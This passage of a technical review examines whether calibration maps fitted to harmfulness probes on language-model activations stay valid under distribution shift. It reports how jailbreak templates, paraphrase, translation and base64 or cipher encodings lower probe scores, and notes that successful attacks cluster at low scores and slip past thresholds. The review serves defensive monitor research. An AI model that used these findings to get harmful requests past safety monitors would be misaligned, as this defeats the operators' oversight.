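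If a is unrestricted, Platt scaling could fit a negative slope and reverse the ranking, which would work if every attack were reversed. But if half the harmful inputs come from the old family at N(3, 1) and half from the reversed one at N(−1, 1), with as many benign inputs as harmful ones, the true rate of harm is 69% at a score of −2, about 18% at a score of 1 and 98% at a score of 3. Neither an increasing nor a decreasing map can follow that curve. The overall AUROC of 0.61 looks like a weak but usable ranking, even though the probe ranks one family almost perfectly and the other backwards. A flexible map could follow the curve, given enough labels, but a second probe that responds to the new family would address the problem more directly.

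### What unlabelled traffic leaves open

An operator can see the scores of new traffic immediately, while labels take time and money. But a stable score distribution does not guarantee that the map is still valid, as a counterexample from Afrin and Shihab shows. Suppose half of all inputs score 1/4 and half score 3/4, and these scores match the true rates of harm in the source data. In one target dataset, nothing changes. In another, three quarters of the low-scoring inputs are harmful, and one quarter of the high-scoring inputs are. Both targets have the same score distribution and overall prevalence of harm as the source, but the frozen map has a calibration error of 0 on the first and 1/2 on the second.

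They also prove that no use of unlabelled target data can overcome this without further assumptions. For example, all target inputs could be identical, with either a quarter or three quarters of them harmful. The two cases look the same without labels, so any procedure must give the same probability q in both, and every q is at least 1/4 away from one of the two true proportions.

Covariate shift is one such assumption. *Distribution-free binary classification* (2020) proves that if the operator also knows how much more or less common each kind of input has become, weighting the source examples by these frequency ratios restores approximate calibration. The paper calls the problem hopeless when the ratios are unknown and arbitrarily badly behaved. A new attack family comes close to that worst case because its prompts do not occur in the source data, so the ratio is infinite and no weighting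 of the source examples can represent them.

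## Experiments on image and tabular classifiers under shift

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019), a Google benchmark, found that on images, temperature scaling with a fixed temperature still beat no calibration under distribution shift, but its benefit shrank as the shift grew, and ensembles of networks did much better. The belief that post-hoc calibration (any calibration map fitted after training) fails under shift comes largely from research on image classifiers, especially this benchmark, but it is broader than the benchmark's results support.

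### The 2019 benchmark

Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on several kinds of data and tested them on inputs that differed more and more from the training data. For images, they used CIFAR-10, which has small photographs in 10 classes, and ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. They distorted the test photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five intensities each, which gave 80 shifted versions of each test set with the correct labels unchanged. They also rotated handwritten digits, held back half the topics in a collection of newsgroup posts, and tested a DNA classifier on unfamiliar bacteria. Finally, they predicted whether users would click on online adverts, using a dataset of 37 million adverts from the company Criteo. To shift this data, they replaced a growing share of the categorical features with random values.

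Every method was fitted on unshifted data only, so the temperature stayed fixed under shift. The main alternatives to temperature scaling were dropout and deep ensembles. Dropout switches off random units of a network and averages the predictions over many such passes. A deep ensemble averages the probabilities of several networks, here 10, trained from different random initial weights.

The table shows the lower quartile, median and upper quartile of ECE across the shifted test sets. An upper quartile of 0.288 means that a quarter of the sets had an ECE of at least 0.288.

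| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Criteo |
|---|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 0.057 / 0.127 / 0.288 | 0.057 / 0.102 / 0.164 | 0.041 / 0.097 / 0.135 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 / 0.049 / 0.180 | 0.031 / 0.072 / 0.129 | 0.055 / 0.113 / 0.149 |
| Dropout | 0.021 / 0.034 / 0.174 | 0.017 / 0.043 / 0.109 | 0.043 / 0.085 / 0.116 |
| Ensemble of 10 | 0.031 / 0.037 / 0.110 | 0.022 / 0.032 / 0.053 | 0.044 / 0.100 / 0.141 |

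Temperature scaling and the other better methods all had low errors on lightly distorted images, but temperature scaling's advantage over the raw network shrank as the distortion increased. On ImageNet, it reduced the raw network's error by 46% at the lower quartile, 29% at the median and 21% at the upper quartile. The ensemble's error at the upper quartile was less than half that of temperature scaling, and five networks achieved most of this gain. A single network with twice as many filters showed no such improvement, so the ensemble's extra size does not explain it.

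Results on the other datasets were mostly similar. On the newsgroup posts, temperature scaling hardly raised the model's uncertainty about unfamiliar topics, and only the ensemble was consistently less certain about them. On the handwritten digits, however, a Bayesian method that learns a distribution for every weight did best under heavy shift, though it proved hard to train on larger problems.

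Criteo most resembles harmfulness detection, since it has two classes and only about a quarter of the examples are positive. At all three quartiles, calibration was worse with the frozen temperature than without it, probably because the fitted temperature was below 1. Random features carry no information about clicks, so a network that still relies on them becomes overconfident, and a temperature below 1 increases that overconfidence.

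The probabilities were also poor in absolute terms. Forecasting the average click rate for every advert would give a Brier score of about 0.38 (with squared errors summed over both classes, as in the benchmark's tables). The raw network's median score was 0.385 and the temperature-scaled network's was 0.391, both slightly worse than this constant forecast. The ensemble did better, at 0.366, but its ECE on Criteo was no lower than the raw network's, and dropout had a better Brier score once more than 60% of the features were random. Deep ensembles were the best method on most metrics and datasets, but they were not a reliable fix for miscalibration under shift.

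Ovadia and colleagues also tested methods that save compute by adding randomness only to a network's last layer. These are the closest thing in the benchmark to varying a linear probe on fixed activations. On CIFAR-10 they did slightly worse than the raw network, with a median ECE of 0.136 for last-layer dropout and 0.135 for a last-layer Bayesian method, against 0.127. On ImageNet, last-layer dropout lowered the median ECE from 0.102 to 0.071, but this only matched temperature scaling.

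### Newer models that start out underconfident

The image networks in the 2019 benchmark were ResNets, then a standard design. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues later found, in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, that the most recent image models at the time were among the best calibrated. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) further complicated the relationship between model age and calibration. It compared three newer models (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older ones (ResNet, Vision Transformer and Swin Transformer) on ImageNet. The shifted data were 95 distorted versions of the test set and two collections of real photographs. ImageNet-V2 has 10,000 new photographs collected by the original procedure, and ImageNet-A has 7,500 that its compilers chose because a ResNet misclassified them.

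The newer models were underconfident on familiar images. ConvNeXt classified 86.2% of them correctly but had an ECE of 0.094, which puts its average confidence at roughly 77%. The Vision Transformer was less accurate, at 81.8%, but better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.038. As distortion increased, the older models' ECE rose, as in the 2019 benchmark, while the newer models' ECE fell. On ImageNet-V2, ECE also rose for the older models, by 0.016 to 0.051, and fell for the newer ones, by 0.022 to 0.037.

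This improvement comes from two errors that partly cancel. In both generations, shift lowers accuracy more than it lowers confidence. This makes overconfident models more overconfident, but underconfident models become better calibrated at first and would become overconfident only if the shift were large enough. Under severe shift, EVA and BEiT were close to becoming overconfident, while ConvNeXt stayed underconfident.

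A calibration map fitted on familiar images removes this safety margin. For ConvNeXt, temperature scaling cut the ECE on familiar images from 0.094 to 0.016 by making the model more confident. The frozen maps still improved ConvNeXt's calibration on ImageNet-V2, but made it worse than before on the harder ImageNet-A. EVA fared worse, with temperature scaling raising its ECE 0.018 above the raw model's at the fourth of five distortion levels and 0.034 above it at the fifth. Isotonic regression and the two other maps that Hekler and colleagues tested also worsened EVA's calibration at those levels. The frozen maps still helped ResNet and the Vision Transformer on ImageNet-V2 and, to a lesser extent, on ImageNet-A.

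Whether the classifier was overconfident or underconfident on source data explains most of this pattern, and probably the Criteo result. If it was overconfident, the fitted temperature is above 1, which lowers its confidence. When shift makes the overconfidence worse, this correction is in the right direction but too small. If the classifier was underconfident, the fitted temperature is below 1 and raises its confidence, which is the wrong direction under a large enough shift.

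Hekler and colleagues found exceptions among image models to the earlier result that a raw model's calibration always gets worse as shift grows. Their findings still support the earlier result that a map fitted on source data loses its value under shift, and for some newer models the map can make calibration worse.

Architecture may not explain the difference either. Hekler and colleagues also fine-tuned ConvNeXt, BEiT, ResNet and the Vision Transformer on medical images, including 10,015 photographs of skin lesions. When they applied 15 kinds of distortion to these photographs, calibration error again rose with classification error for all four models. They conclude that the robustness on ImageNet came from pretraining on vast amounts of similar data. A harmfulness probe is more like the skin classifier, since it pairs a heavily pretrained model with a small, specialised labelled dataset.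 The comparison is loose, because Hekler and colleagues adjusted the whole network and a probe leaves the language model unchanged.

### New subtypes of a familiar class

A new subtype of a class the model already knows is a better stand-in for a new jailbreak technique than blur, which is a poor one. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu, 2026) studied this kind of shift in networks trained to sort photographs into 25 broad categories, such as dog and fungus. The training photographs covered 383 subtypes of these categories, and the test photographs covered 3,872 others. A harmfulness probe faces a similar task when it has to recognise an attack family missing from its training data.

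On the new subtypes, a ResNet's accuracy fell from 91.0% to 60.7%, but its average confidence fell only from 93.4% to 82.3%, and ECE rose from 0.025 to 0.217. To test whether any loss of accuracy would have this effect, Su and colleagues distorted photographs of familiar subtypes until accuracy dropped by the same amount. Averaged over four datasets, confidence fell by 17.3 percentage points on the distorted photographs, compared with 9.9 points on new subtypes. Benchmarks built on distortion may therefore understate how overconfident a classifier will be on unfamiliar objects.

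The frozen temperature was 1.2. It reduced ECE on the new subtypes from 0.217 to 0.178, and on familiar ones from 0.025 to 0.014. It helped most on a dataset of plants and animals with new species from known orders, where ECE on the new species fell from 0.193 to 0.083. Vector scaling, which gives each class its own scale and offset, did worse than a single temperature on the new subtypes in three of the four datasets. A temperature fitted on the new subtypes themselves closed most of the gap, so the main obstacle was the lack of target data rather than the form of the map.

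No such map could fix all of the damage, because confidence also became worse at separating the networks' correct predictions from their mistakes. The AUROC for this task fell by 0.15 to 0.18 on three of the datasets and by 0.05 on the species data. Confidence was also an unreliable way to detect new subtypes. When Su and colleagues set a confidence threshold that flagged 5% of familiar inputs, it flagged at most 16% of unfamiliar ones.

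Two variations bear on how to train a probe. First, when Su and colleagues raised the number of training subtypes per category from one to four while holding the number of images per category fixed, the gap in ECE between new and familiar subtypes shrank from 0.31 to 0.23. If harmfulness probes behave likewise, training on a hundred prompts from each of ten attack families should give better calibration on new families than training on a thousand prompts from one. Second, using a frozen network pretrained on ImageNet reduced the gap from 0.192 to 0.128. Of the setups in their study, this one most resembles a probe because it trains a classifier on fixed features, and two thirds of the gap remained.

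### Comparing the calibration maps

The 2019 benchmark tested temperature scaling but neither Platt scaling with an offset nor isotonic regression. Hekler and colleagues included a version of isotonic regression, and it outperformed temperature scaling on undistorted ImageNet photographs for all six models. Its advantage shrank as distortion increased, and at the highest level temperature scaling was better for the Vision Transformer. On the medical datasets, temperature scaling was more reliable even without shift. This pattern would be expected if flexible maps such as isotonic regression fit some details specific to the source data.

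The largest comparison of the maps has no shift in it. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *CalArena*, ran nearly 2,000 experiments, and the biggest group of two-class tasks consisted of 832 pairings of a model with a tabular dataset. The differences there were small. Platt scaling improved the Brier score by 0.0030 on average, temperature scaling by 0.0024 and isotonic regression by 0.0023, each with a 95% margin of about 0.004. The choice of metric mattered more than the choice of map:

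| Average improvement over the raw classifier | Brier score | Log loss | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling (on logits) | 0.0030 | 0.011 | 0.0075 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.0024 | 0.013 | 0.0067 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.0023 | −0.162 | 0.0181 |
| Binning with equal numbers per bin | −0.0044 | −0.125 | 0.0245 |

Isotonic regression looks more than twice as good as Platt scaling when measured by ECE. It makes log loss clearly worse on average, although with a margin of 0.167 even this is uncertain. The probable cause is that it outputs probabilities of exactly 0 and 1, since a variant that avoids these extremes improved log loss by 0.016. Simple binning ranked first of the 20 methods on ECE and last on the Brier score. A team that selects its calibration map by ECE alone may therefore pick one that makes the probabilities less useful, even before any shift occurs.

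In *CalArena*, fitting Platt scaling to a classifier's logits improved the Brier score almost twice as much as fitting it to the classifier's probabilities (0.0030 against 0.0016). For a probe, this favours using the weighted sum w·x + b as the input rather than its sigmoid. Quadratic scaling had the best average record across the three groups of two-class tasks. It adds a squared term to Platt's formula, which allows for classes whose scores differ in variance.

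Isotonic regression performed best in *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026), a study of models that predict which telephone customers will cancel their contracts. Over 15 random seeds, it was the best map for four of five models. Platt scaling and isotonic regression both roughly halved ECE for the two worst-calibrated models, while temperature scaling failed. The models were trained with extra weight on the rarer class, which pushed their predictions towards two separate peaks. This weighting also makes a model behave as if the rare class were more common than it is, as does a training set that is nearly half harmful. Temperature scaling has no offset to correct this. The study involved no distribution shift, so it gives no reason to expect isotonic regression to keep its lead under shift.

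*Condition-Stratified Robustness Analysis of Post-Hoc Calibration Methods for Probabilistic Classifiers* (Virdee, 2026) directly compares temperature scaling and isotonic regression across changing conditions. Temperature scaling slightly improved the Brier score in all four test conditions, by 0.0002 to 0.0074. Isotonic regression worsened it in three, by 0.027 to 0.056, and improved it by 0.004 in the other. The calibration slopes were 0.76 to 0.95 with temperature scaling but only 0.14 to 0.27 with isotonic regression, which would mean severe overconfidence.

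These numbers fit the theory well but deserve little weight. Virdee identifies neither the dataset nor the four conditions, and gives no confidence intervals for the Brier scores or slopes. The isotonic slopes are also hard to interpret. An output of exactly 0 or 1 has an infinite logit, so anyone computing a slope must first replace these outputs with values like 0.001 and 0.999, and the result can depend heavily on the values chosen. The work of Hekler and colleagues and the isotonic map's behavior at the ends of the score range provide stronger evidence against isotonic regression under shift.

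### From image classifiers to harmfulness probes

A frozen calibration map contains no information about the target distribution, whether the inputs are photographs or prompts, and this limitation carries over most directly to harmfulness probes. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Accuracy* that neither temperature scaling nor ensembles could counteract the loss of calibration under shift, even for linear probes on frozen image encoders.

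Whether the original scores were over- or underconfident should matter for probes too, and an operator can check this before deployment by fitting Platt scaling to the probe's logit. A weakly regularised probe will usually need a slope a below 1, which lowers its confidence. A strongly regularised one may need a slope above 1, which raises its confidence, and its calibrated probabilities then deserve more suspicion on new attacks than the raw ones do. A slope below 1 is only limited reassurance, as the frozen temperature of 1.2 in Su and colleagues shows.

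The size of these effects does not carry over to harmfulness probes. Researchers average results over all severities of image distortion, whereas attackers try many variants and keep the ones that work. ImageNet-A is closer to an attack because it includes only images selected for fooling a model. Distortion also destroys information that the classifier needs, so some loss of confidence is natural. A successful jailbreak, however, has to leave the request clear enough for the language model to answer it, so the activations may still encode that the request is harmful, in a direction that doesn't affect the probe's score.

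The number of classes also limits how low a classifier's confidence can fall. With 1,000 classes, a classifier can spread its probability over many of them, and its confidence can fall almost to 0.1%, but with two classes, confidence in the more likely one never falls below 50%. If a harmful prompt's score moves far enough into the benign range, the probe labels it benign with high confidence, so a rule that sends uncertain cases to a human reviewer will miss it. Image benchmarks also tend to have classes of similar size, so they provide little evidence about a service where one request in 1,000 is harmful.

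The ensemble result needs the most care when applied to probes. Deep ensembles work because networks that start from different random weights learn different features. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights has only one best solution, so ten probes trained on the same activations and labels would converge on the same weights wherever they started. Probes in an ensemble therefore have to differ in some other way, such as being trained on different layers or different prompts.

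## Direct tests of frozen calibration on activation-based scores

The most direct evidence on harmfulness scores comes from Luo and colleagues, who fitted Platt scaling on familiar prompts and applied the frozen map to nine sets of shifted prompts. ECE fell on eight of the sets, but even the lowest ECE was seven times that on source data.

### A frozen Platt map on nine shifted sets

Luo and colleagues score prompts using the attention weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. An attention head is a component that determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it. They insert three trained vectors into the system prompt, at the same place for every input, and record the attention from the input's last token to those vectors in each of the model's 1,024 heads. XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, turns the 1,024 numbers into a score between 0 and 1. They train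 XGBoost on 1,000 safe and 1,000 harmful prompts from BeaverTails, a collection of labelled safety data, and keep another 774 safe and 2,671 harmful prompts for testing.

One shifted set comes from WildJailbreak, a separate collection of jailbreak-style prompts. The other eight are altered versions of the held-out prompts: paraphrases, translations into Chinese, French and Japanese, a translation out of English and back, and encodings in base64 and two letter-substitution ciphers. The calibration test used Platt scaling fitted once, on a 30% slice of source data. The table shows each measure before and after Platt scaling.

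| Prompts | AUROC | ECE | Brier score | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.985 | 0.045 → 0.009 | 0.045 → 0.033 | 0.545 → 1.019 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.850 | 0.366 → 0.146 | 0.272 → 0.104 | 0.508 → 0.994 |
| Paraphrase | 0.858 | 0.203 → 0.065 | 0.202 → 0.135 | 0.320 → 0.626 |
| English round trip | 0.987 | 0.041 → 0.171 | 0.045 → 0.096 | 0.761 → 1.488 |
| Chinese | 0.802 | 0.247 → 0.138 | 0.222 → 0.170 | 0.434 → 0.847 |
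| French | 0.778 | 0.232 → 0.123 | 0.234 → 0.192 | 0.419 → 0.819 |
| Japanese | 0.228 | 0.479 → 0.340 | 0.484 → 0.354 | −0.809 → −1.582 |
| Base64 | 0.507 | 0.708 → 0.283 | 0.682 → 0.262 | 0.016 → 0.030 |
| Rot13 | 0.498 | 0.684 → 0.236 | 0.650 → 0.242 | −0.011 → −0.023 |
| Caesar cipher | 0.517 | 0.746 → 0.399 | 0.732 → 0.344 | 0.056 → 0.113 |

The map's worst result was on the English round trip, where the raw score was fairly well calibrated but the map quadrupled its ECE and doubled its Brier score. AUROC alone would not have revealed the problem, because the probe ranked prompts as well as it did on source data.

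When Luo and colleagues encoded both the harmful and the harmless prompts, the harmfulness score separated them no better than chance. When they encoded only the harmful prompts, AUROC was 0.85 to 0.89, but that result is misleading because a simple statistic that ignores meaning and measures how evenly a prompt uses different characters separated the same classes with an AUROC of at least 0.997.

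The ranking reversed on the Japanese translations. These overlap with one another in three-letter sequences 2.4 times as much as the English originals do, and Luo and colleagues treat the reversal as an artefact of the translation software. The frozen map still lowered ECE on this set, probably because it made the wrong probabilities less extreme.

### The same slope correction everywhere

The frozen map multiplies every logit by the same number a, so it divides every calibration slope by a. The table implies that a is about 0.51, which is the ratio of the raw slope to the calibrated slope on WildJailbreak, the paraphrases and all four translated sets. The map therefore roughly halves every logit and produces the ideal slope of 1 only where the raw slope was about 0.51.

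WildJailbreak happened to have a raw slope of 0.508. The paraphrases had a raw slope of 0.320 and needed a stronger correction, so their calibrated probabilities were still overconfident. If the intercept were zero, a calibrated probability of 95% on the paraphrases would correspond to an actual rate of about 86%. The English round trip had a raw slope of 0.761 and needed a weaker correction, so the map made its probabilities underconfident.

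AUROC doesn't indicate which correction a set needs. It is almost the same on WildJailbreak and the paraphrases, at 0.850 and 0.858, but their calibrated slopes are 0.994 and 0.626. In the Gaussian example, a similar fall in AUROC halved the slope. The paraphrases' slope comes close to that, but WildJailbreak's stays near 1. This can happen because the slope depends on the variance of the scores as well as the distance between the classes. If the variance and the distance both halve, the ranking gets worse but the slope stays the same.

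### The offset and the share of harmful prompts

The slope on WildJailbreak is 0.994, so almost all the remaining error there must come from the intercept. If the true logit is a linear function of the calibrated logit, an ECE of 0.146 requires an intercept of at least 0.59 in absolute value, which means the stated odds of harm are wrong by a factor of at least 1.8. On the English round trip, a slope of 1.488 alone could produce an average error of at most 9 percentage points. The actual error is 17 points, so the intercept must be wrong there too.

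A difference in prevalence between the calibration slice and the shifted sets would cause this kind of error. The score was fitted on equal numbers of safe and harmful prompts, but 77.5% of the held-out source prompts are harmful. If the calibration slice is also 77.5% harmful, Platt scaling should add about ln(0.775/0.225), or 1.24, to the logit. Luo and colleagues report neither the fitted offset nor the share of harmful prompts in each shifted set, but both can be estimated from the results on encoded prompts.

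When a score carries no information about the class, its Brier score is π(1 − π), where π is the prevalence, plus the mean squared difference between the predicted probabilities and π. If the predicted probabilities barely vary, this second term is close to ECE². Subtracting ECE² from the Brier score leaves about 0.18 on all three encoded sets, which corresponds to a prevalence of about 76% or 24%. The higher value matches the prevalence in the pool the encoded prompts came from.

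With 77.5% harmful prompts, an ECE of 0.708 on base64 means that the average raw probability was about 7%, so nearly all encoded prompts were scored as safe. After calibration the average was about 49%. Raising the average that much while halving the logits requires an offset of about 1.3, and the two ciphers give the same figure. This offset is inferred from rounded averages, but it is close to the 1.24 expected from the change in prevalence.

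A map with these two parameters turns a raw probability of 50% into 79%, and a raw probability of 5% into 45%. These calibrated probabilities suit a pool in which more than three quarters of the prompts are harmful, but they are far too high for ordinary traffic. An operator who refuses anything above a calibrated probability of 5% would refuse every prompt with a raw probability above about 0.025%. The English round trip would fit this explanation if it had a smaller share of harmful prompts than the calibration slice.

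The estimate also explains why ECE fell so much on the encoded prompts, since the map raised the average probability towards the true prevalence. But the map's Brier scores of 0.242 to 0.344 are still worse than the 0.174 from always predicting 77.5%.

The other sets may have different proportions of harmful prompts. If 77.5% of WildJailbreak prompts were harmful, flagging all of them would give an F1 of 0.87, yet the best threshold gave only 0.678. Either at most 51% of those prompts are harmful, or the published F1 is an average over the two classes. Luo and colleagues tested how prevalence affects the raw score's calibration error by weighting the WildJailbreak examples so that each class counted for half. ECE fell from 0.366 to 0.149, so more than half of the raw error depended on the class mix. They don't report the same test for the calibrated score, so it is unclear how much of its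 remaining error of 0.146 comes from prevalence.

### Thresholds on the same data

On WildJailbreak, calibration corrected the decision threshold better than the probabilities. A threshold of 0.5 on the raw score gave an F1 of 0.559. The decision rule from the calibrated source data gave 0.667 without any WildJailbreak labels, and the best possible threshold gave 0.678. An operator who needed only a yes-or-no decision and weighted precision and recall as F1 does would have lost very little by freezing the calibration map.

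F1 can fall because a threshold is badly placed, the ranking gets worse or the class mix changes. Luo and colleagues' F1 results therefore support a weaker claim than their conclusion, drawn from the raw scores, that thresholds fail before rankings. On the paraphrases, F1 at a threshold of 0.5 was 0.734, compared with 0.925 on source data. Choosing a new threshold on labelled paraphrases raised it only to 0.769, so a badly placed threshold accounts for a small part of the loss. On the Chinese prompts, the new threshold was slightly worse than the old one (0.719 against 0.731), presumably because Luo and colleagues chose it on a fifth of the data.

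Reweighting both datasets to equal class shares gives a cleaner test. The threshold that was best on the source dataset then had an F1 of 0.790 on WildJailbreak, close to the best possible 0.796. Not all internal scores transfer this well, since two based on the model's tendency to refuse lost about 0.1 or more in the same test.

Thresholds set for a fixed false-positive rate transferred badly. Luo and colleagues used 500 benign prompts from a source dataset to set a threshold that should flag 1% of benign prompts, and it flagged 1.2% of other benign prompts from the same source. On WildJailbreak, it flagged only 0.2% of benign prompts and caught 3% of harmful ones, whereas a 1% threshold suited to that dataset would have caught 25%. On JailbreakBench, another set of harmful and harmless requests, a 1% threshold from BeaverTails was higher than every score, so it blocked nothing. Transferred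 thresholds can also flag too many benign prompts. In *Beyond AUROC*, linear probes with thresholds set for a 5% false-positive rate on curated prompts flagged 12% to 20% of benign prompts from real users.

### How jailbreak wrappers change the score

Luo and colleagues took 100 harmful and 100 benign requests from JailbreakBench and put each into one of five templates, such as a fictional role-play or a claim that the user is an authorised tester. Every request appears both with and without its template, so they could separate the effect of the template from that of the topic. This experiment used a version of the score computed from 20 attention heads.

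Their published effects imply that wrapping lowered the average score of harmful requests by about 0.22 and raised that of benign requests by about 0.03. The gap between the averages shrank from 0.65 to 0.39, and AUROC fell from 0.936 to 0.803. A calibration map can't add 0.22 back to the scores of wrapped harmful requests without also raising the scores of benign requests that scored the same.

Llama also produced harmful text more often for the wrapped requests (27 of 100) than for the plain harmful ones (5 of 100), according to Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. The 27 successful attacks mostly had lower scores than the 73 failures. The AUROC for ranking successes above failures was 0.220, with a 95% interval of 0.109 to 0.343. A filter with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% blocked 42.5% of the failed attacks but only 14.8% (4 of 27) of the successful ones.

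The score estimates whether a request is harmful, not whether the attack will work, so this result doesn't mean the score is miscalibrated. For an operator, though, it makes errors at the low end of the scale more serious, because the successful attacks are concentrated there. The model's internal state did contain information about whether an attack would succeed, since a classifier trained on the same features to predict success reached an AUROC of 0.930 on requests it had not seen in training.

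### Why the results may be worse for linear probes

Boosted trees on attention weights are an unusual harmfulness probe, but Luo and colleagues also fitted two linear classifiers to the same features, a logistic regression and a support vector machine. Both had an AUROC of about 0.98 on source data, the same as XGBoost. Across the shifted sets, the average AUROC was 0.55 for logistic regression, 0.64 for the support vector machine and 0.75 for XGBoost. On the Japanese prompts, the linear classifiers had AUROCs of 0.01 to 0.08, which means they ranked the two classes in almost exactly the wrong order.

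The calibration table covers only XGBoost, so it does not show how a frozen map would affect the linear scores. They would probably fare worse, because their ranking fell closer to chance and they are unbounded, whereas a fixed set of trees has a highest and a lowest possible output. The table also covers only one language model. Luo and colleagues repeated the WildJailbreak ranking test on four other models and found AUROCs between 0.60 and 0.85.

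The operator might not notice the problem from a drop in confidence either. Luo and colleagues cite an experiment on safety classifiers that take frozen embeddings (vectors representing a text) as input. A little random noise in the embeddings lowered AUROC from 0.85 to 0.50, but average confidence fell by only 14%.

### Platt scaling and isotonic regression on linear truth probes

*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026) tests Platt scaling and isotonic calibration on linear probes. The probes predict whether an answer to a medical question is correct, not whether text is harmful. Each probe is a logistic regression on a language model's activations at the last token of the question.

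A language model rewrote 500 exam questions in the style of a textbook, a patient, a clinical note and casual internet prose. Each question appeared with a correct and a wrong answer. The probes were trained on the textbook versions of 400 questions and tested on the other 100 in all four styles. Half of the answers in each style are correct, so a change in prevalence can't explain any loss of calibration.

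The table gives averages over four language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The AUROCs come from all 100 test questions, but the calibration errors come from only half, because the other half was used to fit the calibration maps.

| Style | AUROC | Raw ECE | ECE after Platt scaling | ECE after isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.775 | 0.231 | 0.086 | 0.094 |
| Patient | 0.728 | 0.377 | 0.151 | 0.318 |
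| Clinical note | 0.631 | 0.356 | 0.135 | 0.215 |
| Casual | 0.696 | 0.400 | 0.166 | 0.308 |

Platt scaling and isotonic regression work about equally well on textbook prose. On the other three styles, the average error is 0.15 with Platt scaling and 0.28 with isotonic regression. On the patient style, Platt scaling removes 60% of the raw error, while isotonic regression removes less than a sixth.

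It is unclear whether Mishra and colleagues froze these maps. They describe fitting them on half of the held-out textbook questions, then write that the same protocol ran for every model and style, which could mean that they applied the textbook maps to the other styles or that they refitted the maps for each style. The first reading is more likely given the results. A fresh isotonic map for the patient style would have had about 100 examples, as many as the textbook map, and should have had a similar error, but the reported error was more than three times as large. If they did refit the maps, the comparison is evidence about small samples and not about frozen calibration.

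The small sample also inflates every number in the table. If perfectly calibrated probabilities for 100 answers were spread evenly over six bins, chance differences between stated and observed frequencies would still produce an ECE of about 0.09. The textbook results are no worse than that, so both maps may have been close to perfect there. Mishra and colleagues note that after Platt scaling, only one of their 16 combinations of model and style had an ECE below 0.05, a common standard for good calibration. With so few test answers, even a perfect map would usually miss that standard. The isotonic errors of 0.2 to 0.3 on the other styles are too large for chance to explain.

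Mishra and colleagues attribute the weakness of isotonic regression to overfitting. But on the textbook style, where the sample was just as small, its error was only 0.008 higher than Platt scaling's. If the maps were frozen, their values at the ends of the score range explain the weakness better. For several models, a change of style pushed nearly all raw probabilities close to 0 or close to 1, so a map's ECE depends mostly on the value it assigns at that end.

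Platt scaling pulled extreme probabilities toward the middle. On one statistics question, the Llama-3-8B probe gave the wrong answer a raw probability of 1.000 of being correct and the right answer 0.003. Platt scaling changed these to 0.795 and 0.249, which are much less confident but still in the wrong order. If a new style moves all answers to the top of the scale and half of them are correct, a map that gives 0.8 there is off by 0.3, while an isotonic map whose last step is 1 is off by 0.5.

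The best cut-off on the raw score also varied widely across writing styles. For Llama-3-8B, it was 0.64 on textbook prose, 0.97 on the patient style, 1.00 on clinical notes and 0.04 on casual prose. These values are noisy because Mishra and colleagues chose each one on the same 200 answers they used to measure its accuracy. Even so, the best cut-offs raised accuracy by only 2.5 to 5.5 percentage points over a cut-off of 0.5. On clinical notes, accuracy was 59.5% at 0.5 and 65% at the best cut-off, compared with 74% on textbook prose at 0.5. Most of the lost accuracy came from worse ranking, as it did on Luo and colleagues' paraphrases.

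### Related probes and stated confidence

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) also reports how calibration varies between datasets, but gives less detail about calibration maps. It trained probes on synthetic conversations to detect high-stakes situations and tested them on several other datasets. The probes mostly underestimated the stakes relative to GPT-4o's judgments. Calibration was particularly poor on a mental-health dataset, where ranking was also weak. An operator who took those scores as probabilities would miss more high-stakes conversations than expected.

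A shift in difficulty can also hurt calibration within a single subject. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) trained probes to predict whether a model's answers to math problems were correct. Probes trained on either of two standard datasets, MATH and GSM8K, stayed satisfactorily calibrated on the other but were less well calibrated on problems from AIME, a harder competition.

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) tested isotonic regression on the confidence a language model states in words. The paper's own method trains the model to state the confidence estimated by a probe on its activations. Isotonic regression was competitive on familiar kinds of question, but on unfamiliar ones its ECE was more than twice that of the paper's method.

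The paper also tested the probe's ranking and its numerical values separately, and only the ranking helped under shift. Giving the model's confidences the probe's values while keeping their original order halved ECE on familiar questions, from 0.096 to 0.047, but barely changed it on unfamiliar ones, from 0.228 to 0.233. Using the probe's ranking alone lowered ECE on unfamiliar questions from 0.228 to 0.145.

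### Unseen attack families

No published test appears to fit isotonic regression to a linear harmfulness probe and apply the frozen map to unseen jailbreak families. The nearest substitute is *Escalate or Close* (2026), which compares all three standard maps on detectors of attacks against websites. These detectors read the text of a web request, not a language model's activations, and decide whether to pass the request on for closer inspection. Each test leaves one attack family out of the training data.

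With temperature scaling or isotonic regression, the detectors trained on labelled attacks still gave 20% to 33% of attacks from unseen families a probability below 5%, so an operator who acts only on probabilities above 5% would have missed them. These figures include only cases where the map was still well calibrated on the known families, so checking calibration on known attacks would not have revealed the failure.

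The size of the failure depended heavily on the attack family. One detector was ModernBERT, a small language model that the researchers trained to classify requests. When its training data included no path-traversal attacks, which try to read files outside the permitted folders, it gave 59% of them a probability below 5% of being an attack. The researchers decoded the requests and retrained the detector to check whether encoding was to blame, but the share rose slightly, to 62%. The retrained detector still flagged about 98% or more of the attacks from two other unseen families, which inject scripts into web pages or run commands on a server. An average over the three families would hide the fact that most path-traversal attacks get through.

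## Cross-dataset tests of harmfulness probes and their thresholds

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested a linear probe on datasets missing from its training data and found that the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73. Neither Fomin nor the other researchers who have tested such probes across datasets fitted a calibration map. Their results are still relevant to frozen calibration, because a frozen map gives a raw score the same probability whichever dataset the prompt comes from.

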